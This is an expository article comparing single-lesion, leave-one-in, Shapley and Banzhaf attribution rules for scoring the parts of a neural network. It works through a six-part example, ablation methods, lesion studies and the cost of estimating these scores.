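# Which attribution rule fits which question about a neural network: pruning, removing a behavior, repair, and predicting multiple knockouts

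## Parts, knockouts and why an effect depends on what else is intact

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights used in that arithmetic until the outputs fit many examples. Nobody chooses what each piece of the network does, so researchers who want to find out often switch a piece off, run the network again and measure how much worse or better the result is. Attribution turns these measurements into a score for each piece.

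Four attribution rules are common. The single-lesion effect of a piece is the loss from switching off that piece alone. The leave-one-in effect is the gain from having only that piece switched on. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value come from game theory, where they divide credit among players who can form coalitions. Both average a piece's effect over many combinations of the other pieces, but they weight those combinations differently. The same piece can score high under one rule and zero under another because its contribution depends on which other pieces are working.

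### Parts

A part is any unit of the network that an experimenter can switch off. The smallest part usually chosen is a neuron, a single number computed from the previous layer. In image classifiers, the part is often a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and responds to one kind of pattern. Most language models today are transformers, whose usual parts are attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each word position separately.

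A network can be divided into parts in several ways. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, used 2,306 filters in a small image classifier, 22,720 filters in a larger one, and 82,944 rows of weight matrices in a vision transformer. The choice of parts can change the result of a knockout experiment. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided five language models into heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 parts per model) and, separately, into single neurons (229,376 to 350,208). For each of six tasks, they collected the parts that scored highest on at least half of the examples and switched them off. With heads and MLP blocks, a task lost about as much accuracy from losing another task's set as from losing its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another.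 With neurons, a task lost far more accuracy from losing its own set. So a claim about where a network performs a task holds only for a stated list of parts.

### Three ways to switch a part off

Switching a part off is called a knockout, a lesion or an ablation. The experimenter overrides the part's output, leaving all other weights unchanged and doing no retraining. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three usual replacements. Zero ablation replaces the part's value with zero on every input. Mean ablation uses the part's average value over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the part's value on a different input, drawn at random. Each replacement is chosen to contain no information about the current input. Other constants are possible, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds the neuron's most frequent value.

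None of these removes the part. The later layers still receive a number in that position and compute with it, and they were trained with the part intact. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that follow. In deletion, the part's information about this particular input is lost. In spoofing, the replacement value itself acts as a signal, which may be false or nonsensical. Suppose a neuron stays near 5 on all ordinary inputs, with only slight variation. The later layers never received a zero there in training, so they may produce garbage even if the slight variation meant nothing. A resampled value is realistic on its own but can contradict the rest of the computation, as when one head passes on a name from another sentence. An average may be a value that the part never takes. Shah and colleagues make the same point in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal". Zeroing shifts the network's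 internal values away from their normal range, and their scores predict the result of that shift.

The spoofing effect is considerable, at least in the one case that Li and Janson measured part by part. They tested GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on finishing a sentence with the right one of two names. For every head and MLP block, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm, reasoning that any harm beyond this minimum must come from the replacement value. For the median part, the minimum was 11.1 percent of the harm from zeroing, 33.0 percent of the harm from using the mean and 17.7 percent of the harm from resampling. The ranking of the parts also depended on the replacement. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful, hand-built knockout that used a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing and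 about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling.

Setting a part's output to zero can do more or less damage than setting it to its mean, depending on the kind of network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing filters in convolutional image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. This may be because filters in such networks often output zero anyway. Transformers tend to show the opposite pattern. Their heads and MLP blocks all add their outputs to one running sum, the residual stream, which every later part reads, so zeroing a part with no role in the task can still push later parts out of their normal range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how to cut a language model down to the parts one task needs. In its experiments, more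 parts had to be kept with zeroing than with mean ablation to reach the same performance.

Some results don't depend on the kind of knockout. Li and Subramani, for example, repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zeroing. But the size of an effect under one kind of knockout is not an estimate of its size under another.

### The outcome as a function of the intact parts

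N is the set of all parts, and S is any set of parts that an experimenter leaves intact while knocking out the rest. The outcome v(S) is measured on the network in that state. Each kind of knockout has its own function v, because a network whose missing parts output zeros differs from one whose missing parts output averages. Some researchers, including Shah and colleagues, instead index the function by the knocked-out parts, so its value for a knocked-out set equals v of the remaining parts.

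With n parts there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Six parts give 64 sets, few enough to test them all. The smallest model in Li and Subramani's study has 234 heads and MLP blocks, which give about 10⁷⁰ sets, so for real models researchers can only compute v for a sample of them.

The experimenter also has to choose what to measure, and four choices are usual:

- Accuracy is the share of test questions that the network gets right. Li and Subramani used 200 held-out questions per task and counted an answer as right if the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) was the correct one.
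- Loss is a graded measure of error. Since a lower loss is better, v needs the opposite sign. Li and Janson measure it against the intact model's own predictions and not against the correct labels, so a knockout that corrects one of the model's mistakes counts as damage.
- The logit margin is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its highest raw score for any wrong one. Shah and colleagues use it, one test example at a time.
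- A specific behavior can be anything that someone can count: points in a game, or the rate at which a chatbot refuses a request.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin. If a knockout shrinks the margin on every example from 5 to 1, its effect is large when measured by margin and zero when measured by accuracy. If a second knockout then lowers every margin by another 2, the margins become negative, and the second knockout seems to do all the damage if judged by accuracy. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, list this dependence on the metric among the limits of knockout studies, since different metrics can rank the same heads differently. The outcome can also consist of many values. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, score units by their contributions across thousands of output pixels,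 tokens or logits, so each unit receives a map instead of a single score.

In game theory, v is 0 by convention when nothing is intact. A classifier with every part knocked out will still sometimes be right by chance, so we subtract that baseline from every outcome to follow the convention.

### A network with six parts

A small invented network with six parts, A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and H, shows how a part's effect depends on which others are intact. The three A parts are interchangeable. The outcome gains 6 if at least one of them is intact, and a second or third adds nothing. The outcome gains 4 only if B1 and B2 are both intact. H lowers the outcome by 2 whenever it is intact. The outcome is therefore 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 for the full network and 0 with every part knocked out.

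| Intact parts | Outcome v |
|---|---|
| All six | 8 |
| All except A1 | 8 |
| All except A1 and A2 | 8 |
| All except A1, A2 and A3 | 2 |
| All except B1 | 4 |
| All except B1 and B2 | 4 |
| All except H | 10 |
| A1 only | 6 |
| B1 only | 0 |
| H only | −2 |
| None | 0 |

A part's contribution is the outcome with that part intact minus the outcome with it knocked out, when the same other parts are intact in both cases. The set of those other intact parts is called the context. If v(S) is the outcome when only the parts in S are intact, then part i contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) in context S.

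A1 contributes 0 if A2 or A3 is intact, because the outcome already includes the 6, and it contributes 6 if both are out. The other five parts can be intact or out in 32 combinations, or contexts, and A1 contributes 0 in 24 of them and 6 in the other 8. B1 contributes 4 in the 16 contexts where B2 is intact and 0 in the 16 where B2 is out. Redundant parts therefore look most valuable when their companions are missing, while cooperating parts look most valuable when their companions are present. Only H contributes the same amount, −2, in all 32 contexts.

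Knocking out A1 in the full network causes no change, but this doesn't show that A1 does nothing or that the network can do without the A parts. Kadem and Zheng make the general point about attention heads. When the effect of removing one head depends on whether another is present, they attribute importance to the interaction rather than to the head. Saying how important A1 is therefore requires choosing a context, or a way of averaging over contexts.

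### How lesion studies met the problem

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone knocked out attention heads. For more than a century they inferred what a brain region does from what patients or animals could no longer do after losing it. The strongest form of this inference was the double dissociation. If damage to region a disturbed ability A but not B, and damage to region b disturbed B but not A, the two abilities were taken to be independent and to belong to a and b. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested such inferences on a simulated network of the thalamus and cortex, where they controlled the damage. Every conventional type of inference, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

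In the Sprague effect, observed in real brains, a first lesion destroys an ability and a second lesion elsewhere partly or wholly restores it. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* (Lomber, Payne and colleagues, 2002) describes a reversible version in cats. Cooling a patch of parietal cortex on one side of the brain makes the animal ignore the opposite half of its visual field, and cooling the matching patch on the other side as well reverses the neglect. So when the first patch is cooled, the second has a negative contribution to orienting toward the neglected side, whereas H is harmful in every context.

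Researchers responded by damaging several elements at once, in many combinations. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) used small neural networks that controlled simulated agents. They gave each element the value that best predicted performance after multiple lesions, and these values predicted much better than single-lesion effects did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) then brought in the Shapley value in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. It was easy to apply because a lesion experiment already has the form of a coalition game, in which the intact elements are the coalition and the performance is its worth.

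Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to living systems, where the results include patterns similar to both of those in the six-part network. In yeast, they studied five genes that help cells survive ultraviolet damage, using measurements for 21 of the 32 knockout combinations and predicting the others with a regression model. Every term in the compact formula they fitted to survival includes the gene *RAD18*, so no other gene contributes anything when *RAD18* is missing, much as B1 contributes nothing without B2. In three of the four chemical tests on the worm *C. elegans*, the neuron pair ASE, the most important one for finding food by smell or taste, contributed less when another pair, ASH, was intact.

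Human patients do not have every possible combination of injured brain regions. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, hold that, strictly, the true contributions of regions can be inferred only from all combinations of intact and injured regions. With eight regions in each half of the brain, there are 256 combinations per side. Their 148 stroke patients supplied 77 cases on the left and 72 on the right (one patient without a lesion in any region counted for both). A machine-learning model predicted the outcomes for the missing combinations, so the scores are based partly on measurements and partly on predictions. More recently, *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applied the approach to 272 patients and 150 regions and fibre tracts.

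Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a very small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and measured its game score. Knocking out neuron 0 alone hardly changed the score, but when they averaged over many combinations of knockouts, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron. Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, even though silencing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost none.

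Whether a neuron appeared harmful also depended on which others were intact. Knocking out neuron 4 or −5 (in Fakhar and Hilgetag's numbering) on its own raised the network's score, but over many combinations of knockouts, the clearly harmful neuron was −4. This pattern may not carry over to large trained models, because the network's wiring came from an evolutionary search and it played only modestly, with an average score of 337 against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Still, the network was small enough for the experimenters to lesion every neuron and connection, and single lesions gave the wrong ranking.

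## The four rules and the question each one answers

Fakhar and Hilgetag found that lesioning neuron 0 alone had almost no effect, but that neuron 0 had the largest effect on average. Both results were accurate because they measured the neuron's effect with the other neurons in different states. The four common attribution rules differ in the same way.

### Four formulas

Every rule starts from part i's contribution in a context S, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The single-lesion effect uses only the context in which all the other parts are intact. If N \ {i} stands for all parts except i, the single-lesion effect is

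v(N) − v(N \ {i}).

The leave-one-in effect also uses a single context, the empty one:

v({i}) − v(∅).

The other two rules average over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his in 1953, as a way to value a player's position in a game:

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all contexts S.

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is the number of ways to order n parts. Suppose we start with every part off and switch them on one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of part i is the average change in outcome when i comes on. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, describe the same weights as the result of first drawing the size of the context, with every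 size equally likely, and then drawing a context of that size.

John Banzhaf's rule, from a 1965 law review article on weighted voting, gives every context the same weight:

(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

In the six-part network, switching on A1 adds 6 only if it comes before A2 and A3, which happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 2. Switching on B1 adds 4 only if B2 is already on, which happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is also 2. From the earlier count of contexts, the Banzhaf values are 6 × 8/32 = 1.5 for A1 and 4 × 16/32 = 2 for B1.

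The Shapley value gives extreme contexts much more weight than the Banzhaf value does. With six parts, the context in which everything else is intact has a weight of 1/6 in the Shapley value and 1/32 in the Banzhaf value. With the 234 heads and MLP blocks of the smallest model in Li and Subramani's study, the weights would be 1/234 and about one in 10⁷⁰. In a model of that size, a single lesion therefore makes a small contribution to a Shapley value and practically none to a Banzhaf value.

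### The expected outcome and its slope

One function connects all four rules. Suppose an experimenter keeps each part intact with probability p, independently of the others, and knocks out the rest. The average outcome over many such draws is F(p). In the six-part network, at least one A part survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, both B parts survive with probability p², and H survives with probability p. So

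F(p) = 6[1 − (1 − p)³] + 4p² − 2p,

which is 0 at p = 0, 5.25 at p = 1/2 and 8 at p = 1.

To isolate one part, we give every part its own keep-probability, x₁ to xₙ. The expected outcome is then

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) × (the product of xⱼ for every part j in S) × (the product of 1 − xⱼ for every part j outside S),

summed over all sets S. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this function in 1972 as the multilinear extension of a game. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, differentiates it to find one player's expected contribution, and the steps are short.

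Part i is intact with probability xᵢ and out with probability 1 − xᵢ. Let E₁ be the average outcome when it is intact and E₀ the average when it is out, both taken over the random states of the other parts. Then

F = xᵢE₁ + (1 − xᵢ)E₀ = E₀ + xᵢ(E₁ − E₀).

Neither E₁ nor E₀ depends on xᵢ. So if we vary xᵢ and hold the other probabilities still, F follows a straight line with slope E₁ − E₀. That slope is the average contribution of part i, over contexts drawn with the other parts' keep-probabilities. When all those probabilities equal p, the slope is

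Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

which is the weighted Banzhaf value of part i at p. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, prove the general version, in which each player has a separate probability and the index also covers interactions among several players.

The four rules follow by choosing p:

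- As p approaches 1, the context with every other part intact takes all the probability, and the slope becomes the single-lesion effect.
- As p approaches 0, only the empty context is left, and the slope becomes the leave-one-in effect.
- At p = 1/2, each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts has the same probability, so the slope is the Banzhaf value.
- Averaging the slope over all p from 0 to 1, with every p equally likely, gives the Shapley value. The average of p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) over that range is |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, exactly Shapley's weight.

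In the six-part network, A1 contributes 6 when A2 and A3 are both knocked out, so its slope is 6(1 − p)². B1 contributes 4 when B2 is intact, so its slope is 4p. H's slope is −2 at every p.

| Rule | Keep-probability of the other parts | Each A part | Each B part | H | Sum over all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Leave-one-in effect | 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 16 |
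| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | −2 | 6.5 |
| Shapley value | average over all p | 2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

An A part scores higher than a B part when p is below about 0.45, and lower when p is above that. The Banzhaf value uses p = 0.5, so it scores the B part higher. The Shapley value averages over all values of p, and here it gives the two parts exactly the same score.

Looking only at the two extremes can miss a part altogether. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a three-person majority vote. As a network, it would have three parts and an outcome of 1 whenever at least two are intact. Each part's slope is 2p(1 − p). Knocking out any one part changes nothing, and neither does switching on any one part alone. Both the single-lesion and leave-one-in effects are therefore 0, and a researcher who ran only those two tests would conclude that no part did anything. Yet each part has a Banzhaf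 value of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

### One unknown probability or many

Two of the rules also apply when p is unknown. Marichal and Mathonet suppose that the players act independently, each with an unknown probability. Averaging the weighted values gives the Banzhaf value if each player has a separate probability that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value if all the players share one such probability.

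The idea comes from the study of voting. Philip Straffin called the two conditions independence and homogeneity in 1977, and Leech later showed that the first was stricter than necessary. For the Banzhaf value, each part's probability can come from any distribution with a mean of 1/2, as long as the probabilities are independent. F is linear in each part's probability, so an independent probability affects the result only through its mean. The Shapley value requires the shared probability to be uniformly distributed. Leech concludes that Shapley's index suits a voting body whose members share common values, and Banzhaf's suits one whose members vote independently.

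The two values differ for the A parts. With separate unknown probabilities, A2 and A3 are both out a quarter of the time, so A1 scores 6 × 1/4, or 1.5. With a shared unknown probability, finding A2 out is evidence that p is low, which raises the chance that A3 is also out from 1/2 to 2/3. Both are then out a third of the time, so A1 scores 6 × 1/3, or 2. B1's contribution depends only on B2, which is intact half the time under either assumption, so its two values are equal. More generally, Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal whenever the outcome has no interactions among three or more parts.

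A shared unknown probability is a reasonable model of damage that affects all parts of a network alike but with unknown severity. Independent coin flips are a reasonable model of an experiment that chooses which parts to remove by flipping coins. Neither is a good model of a stroke, which tends to injure neighboring regions together. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) develops a wider class of values that covers such cases. A probabilistic value is a part's average contribution under any stated distribution of contexts, so a researcher who knew how often each pattern of injury occurs could use those frequencies as the weights.

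### How a question selects a rule

The single-lesion effect, 4, is the loss to expect from knocking out B1 and leaving everything else running. Averaging in the contexts where B2 is out would make the estimate worse. For choosing a single part to keep, the right measure is the leave-one-in effect, which is 6 for an A part and 0 for a B part. The Banzhaf value is the average effect of keeping B1 when a fair coin flip decides whether each of the other parts is kept or knocked out.

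A question may also need a rule other than these four. Suppose that hardware faults knock out each part independently with a probability of 10 percent, so the keep-probability p is 0.9, and an engineer can protect one part from failing. Protecting a part raises its keep-probability to 1, which raises the expected outcome by a tenth of that part's slope. The slope is 0.06 for an A part and 3.6 for a B part, so the engineer should protect a B part. Shapley scores are equal for A and B parts, so they would not have helped the engineer choose.

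The question should determine the rule, because a planned intervention on a part takes place while the other parts are in some state. We may know that state, which gives us a single context, or only how likely the various states are, which gives us a distribution of contexts. In both cases the expected effect of the intervention is the part's average contribution over those contexts, so better mathematical properties don't justify using a different average.

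The argument is weaker when the intervention doesn't determine the contexts in advance. If a researcher removes the 40 lowest-scoring parts, the scores determine which other parts are missing, so those parts are not a random sample and a fixed p can only approximate the contexts that matter. The argument also doesn't apply to the question "How important is A1?", which specifies no intervention. There are two obvious ways to average neutrally over contexts in that case. Giving every context equal weight produces the Banzhaf value, and giving every context size equal weight produces the Shapley value. Either is defensible if the researcher states it as an assumption, and the choice changes A1's score from 1.5 to 2.

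### Do Shapley's axioms pick out one correct rule?

Defenders of the Shapley value have a different reply. They argue that any sensible score should satisfy a few simple conditions, or axioms, and that only the Shapley value satisfies them all. If so, the choice of rule wouldn't depend on the question. There are four conditions in the usual modern list:

- Null player: a part that contributes nothing in any context scores 0.
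- Symmetry: two parts that make the same contributions in the same contexts have the same score.
- Additivity: if we add two outcomes together, such as performance on two tasks, each part's score is the sum of its two separate scores.
- Efficiency: the scores of all the parts sum to the outcome of the full network, v(N).

According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley listed only three axioms because his efficiency axiom also covered null players. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that the axioms still single out the Shapley value even if we apply them only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of a single game. In a network, a subgame is what remains when some parts are permanently removed. This answers the complaint that the axioms compare different games while a researcher has only one network. Young (1982),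 in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaces additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a part's score not fall if its contribution in every context stays the same or rises. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this again leaves only the Shapley value.

But every version of the theorem requires efficiency, meaning that the scores sum to v(N), and this is the only condition above that the single-lesion effect, the leave-one-in effect and the Banzhaf value fail. Each of these three rules averages a part's contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the context. A part whose contributions are all 0 therefore scores 0, matching parts get matching scores, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Young's monotonicity condition holds for the same reason.

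*Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) identifies all the rules that remain possible without that condition. It keeps linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) and symmetry. It also requires that no part score below zero if adding parts never lowers the outcome, and that each part score its own contribution if contributions never depend on context. Any rule that satisfies these conditions for games with every finite number of players is an average of the slope of F over p, under some distribution of p between 0 and 1. Putting all the probability at 1, 0 or 1/2 gives the first three rules in the table, and spreading it evenly gives Shapley's. For a fixed number of players, the conditions allow more rules, since any weighting of context sizes satisfies them.

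F also shows why only an even spread satisfies efficiency. As p rises from 0 to 1 for all parts together, F goes from 0 to v(N), and its rate of change at any p is the sum of all the parts' slopes there. Averaging each part's slope evenly over p therefore gives scores that sum to v(N).

To see that no other distribution of p works, suppose the outcome is 1 when k particular parts are all intact and 0 otherwise. Each of those parts has slope pᵏ⁻¹, so their scores sum to 1 only if pᵏ⁻¹ averages 1/k. This must hold for every k, and only the uniform distribution has all those averages. The Banzhaf value, which sets p to 1/2, meets this condition for one or two parts but not for three, because (1/2)² is 1/4, not 1/3.

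The same thing happens in the six-part network. The two B parts have Banzhaf values that sum to 4, which is what the pair adds to the outcome. The three A parts have values that sum to 4.5, although together they add 6. With H's value of −2, the total is 6.5 instead of 8. Multiplying every Banzhaf value by 8/6.5 would give the right total, but it would change H's score to about −2.46, even though H lowers the outcome by exactly 2 in every context. Leech describes a similar rescaling for voting, which divides each member's value by the sum of all the values so that the shares add up to 1.

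In practice, this excludes the Banzhaf value only if someone needs the scores to sum to the total, a condition called efficiency. Dubey and colleagues write that "efficiency is a natural requirement" when a value describes fair division. They were judging the prospects of a player in a given role, and for that purpose they had reason to leave it out.

Someone might want to divide credit for the 8 points fairly among the network's parts, so that the credits add up to 8. Shapley values do this well, giving 6 to the A parts together, 4 to the B parts and −2 to H. Keinan and colleagues had this use in mind when they called their method fair attribution.

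The four practical questions about networks are of a different kind. Someone pruning the network needs to know what will be left. A1 and B1 both have a Shapley score of 2, but removing A1 leaves the total unchanged, while removing B1 lowers it by 4. To remove the behavior worth 6 points, a researcher must remove all three A parts, which can't be inferred from their scores of 2 each. Repair starts from a damaged network. If all three A parts and B1 are missing, restoring A1 adds 6 and restoring B1 adds 4, regardless of their shares of the intact network's total.

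Predicting the joint effect of several knockouts comes closest to needing efficiency, since one way to predict it is to add up scores. But efficiency guarantees an exact sum only when every part is knocked out at once, a case that hardly needs predicting. Faigle and Grabisch explain that Shapley values come from fitting a sum of scores to the outcomes with the total forced to equal v(N), while Banzhaf values come from a fit without that constraint.

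### When single lesions and Shapley values agree

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) use the axioms to argue against single lesions, also called leave-one-out, as a way to explain a language model's prediction by scoring its words, word representations or neurons. They describe the Shapley value as the only rule that meets the null-player, symmetry and additivity conditions. That is a mistake, because single-lesion effects meet all three too. The uniqueness theorem also requires efficiency, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention separately as an additional property.

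Their main result about leave-one-out is that such scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. The proof sorts the orders in which the parts come on. Part i comes last in 1/n of them, and in those its contribution is the single-lesion effect. So

Shapley value = (1/n) × single-lesion effect + (1 − 1/n) × average contribution in the orders where i is not last.

B1 has a single-lesion effect of 4 and an average effect of 1.6 over the other orders, so its overall average is 4/6 + (5/6) × 1.6 = 2. A1 has a single-lesion effect of 0 and an average effect of 2.4 over the other orders, which also gives 2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the two rules differ whenever a part contributes anything in a context other than the full one.

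This claim is slightly too strong. H contributes −2 in every context, so both terms average −2 and the two rules agree exactly. The rules agree if and only if the average over the other orders equals the single-lesion effect. That always holds when a part's contribution doesn't depend on context, and otherwise only by coincidence. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky overlooked the context-independent case, although their own positive result is an instance of it. In that result, the players all come from one layer of a model, the payoff is the total flow through a network built from the attention weights of several layers, and each player adds the same amount to every coalition.

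The correction matters little for trained networks, where parts depend on one another and the rules usually disagree. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which two representations play the same critical role but only one is needed. Leave-one-out gives both of them 0, while their Shapley values are equal and positive. The A parts are the same case with three copies. The 0 is correct if the question is what happens when one copy is removed, and it counts against leave-one-out only if the question is whether a part ever matters.

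A part with a Shapley value of 0 may still matter. The null-player axiom guarantees that an idle part scores 0, but a part that helps in some contexts and does harm in others can also average to 0. To show that a part never matters, a researcher would have to check its contribution in every context, or show that no contribution can be negative, in which case an average of 0 means that every contribution is 0.

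### Questions about a set of parts

Each question so far has been about one part of the network, with the other parts in some state. Many practical questions are about a set of parts, such as whether a network still works without 40 particular heads. Adding up the heads' individual scores may not answer such a question.

For the Banzhaf value, we know exactly what such a sum leaves out. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) defines the influence of a set as the gain from having the whole set intact instead of none of it, averaged over all contexts formed by the other parts. For a pair, this influence equals the sum of the two Banzhaf values. Having A1 and A2 adds 6 in the half of contexts where A3 is out, so their influence is 3, which matches 1.5 + 1.5. For three parts, the sum is short by a quarter of their three-way interaction,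 the part of the joint behavior that no pair accounts for. For the A parts that interaction is 6, so the sum of 4.5 is 1.5 short of the correct influence of 6. For larger sets, the sum also leaves out interactions among five parts, seven parts and so on.

Even a correct influence is an average over contexts. The influence of A1 and A2 is 3, but no context gives that value. Knocking out both has an effect of 0 in the intact network, where A3 compensates for them, and an effect of 6 if A3 is already out.

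Changing the rule can't fix this, because two networks can have identical per-part scores and still behave differently. Suppose each network has four parts, C1 to C4. In the first, the outcome gains 4 if C1 and C2 are both intact, and another 4 if C3 and C4 are both intact. In the second, the pairs are C1 with C3 and C2 with C4. Every part has slope 4p in both networks, so each has a single-lesion effect of 4, a leave-one-in effect of 0, and Shapley and Banzhaf values of 2. Any other weighting of p also gives matching scores. Yet knocking out C1 and C2 together reduces the outcome by 4 in the first network and by 8, the whole outcome, in the second. A researcher can't tell the two networks apart from per-part scores, even exact ones, and has to knock out the pair or measure how the parts interact.

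## What practical estimates of these rules measure

Published Shapley and Banzhaf scores for real models are estimated from a limited selection of contexts. The choice of contexts affects the scores as much as the formula does, so an estimate named after one rule can be closer to what another rule measures.

### The cost of exact values

A run measures the network's outcome over all the test examples with a given set of parts knocked out. The single-lesion effects of n parts take n + 1 runs, one with the network intact and one with each part knocked out. Leave-one-in effects also take n + 1 runs, one with everything knocked out and one with each part restored on its own. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values take 2ⁿ runs, because every set of parts enters the average. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, put the practical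 limit for exact Shapley values at 15 to 20 parts. The 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, would take more than four billion runs.

Exact values remain practical when there are very few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of one attention head among its three input channels (query, key and value), which requires evaluating only eight states.

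### Random orders

The standard way to estimate the Shapley value follows its definition. The experimenter starts with the intact network and knocks out its parts one at a time in a random order. Each drop in the outcome is one sample of the knocked-out part's contribution. One order takes about n runs and gives a sample for every part, because each run is both the "after" of one knockout and the "before" of the next. The average over many orders is unbiased. Sampling this way misses contexts only by chance, and it draws context sizes in the proportions the Shapley formula requires.

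Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which grew out of the lesion studies of Keinan and colleagues, works this way. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 orders on their game-playing network. They found that larger samples gave consistent values but warned that other networks might need more orders. Dixit and colleagues also used 1,000 orders on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight alternative blocks, called experts. With 256 experts, this meant up to 256,000 runs. The job took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, even with the weights reduced to 4-bit precision and short tests of 30 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 15 sentences for each language.

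The scores in such an estimate always add up to the correct total, so checking their sum doesn't show whether the individual scores are accurate. Within any one order, the changes sum to the gap between the intact network and the fully knocked-out one. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency after a single order, when most of them are still nearly useless.

A better check is how much a part's contribution varies from order to order. H contributes −2 in every order, so one order gives its value exactly. A1 contributes 6 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 2.83. After 1,000 orders, its score of 2 has a standard error of about 0.09. If another part had the same spread and a true value of 1.8, separating the two by two standard errors would take 1,600 orders for each part, assuming independent samples. Halving the gap would quadruple that number. Parts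 with backups are the hardest to rank because their contribution is usually zero and occasionally large.

### Stopping an order early

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by replacing a filter's output with its mean to knock it out. Knocking out all the filters one at a time, in a single order, takes 17,216 runs. They reduced the number of runs with truncation and a bandit procedure.

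Truncation ends an order once accuracy falls below a threshold. The algorithm records a contribution of 0 for every filter still intact and starts a new order. Knocking out about a tenth of the filters at random was enough to ruin the classifier, so most orders ended with fewer than 1,500 filters out. For 3,000 orders, this comes to roughly 4.5 million runs instead of nearly 52 million. (An appendix prints a total ten times higher than its own figures imply.)

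Ghorbani and Zou used a bandit procedure to find the 100 most important filters. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and samples only the filters whose interval still includes the 100th-highest score. On a smaller classifier with 2,976 filters, their full algorithm needed 8.7 percent as many samples as plain random orders, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. The bandit procedure leaves out no type of context, but it gives rougher scores to filters whose scores are far from the 100th-highest, so it is better suited to finding the top 100 than the least useful filters. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same procedure for networks that learn one task after another.

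Truncation leaves out contexts in which few parts are intact. If every order stops when a tenth of the parts are out, the score in the slope formula includes only the slopes from p = 0.9 to p = 1 and counts the rest as 0. A part with A1's slope, 6(1 − p)², then scores 0.002, and a part with B1's slope, 4p, scores 0.38. Dividing by 0.1, the length of the range, gives average slopes of 0.02 and 3.8. The truncated scores rank B1 above A1, as the single-lesion effects of 4 and 0 do, although both parts have a Shapley value of 2.

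Ghorbani and Zou do not draw that inference, but their algorithm is consistent with it. Below the threshold, the algorithm copies the last outcome forward, so every later contribution is zero by construction.

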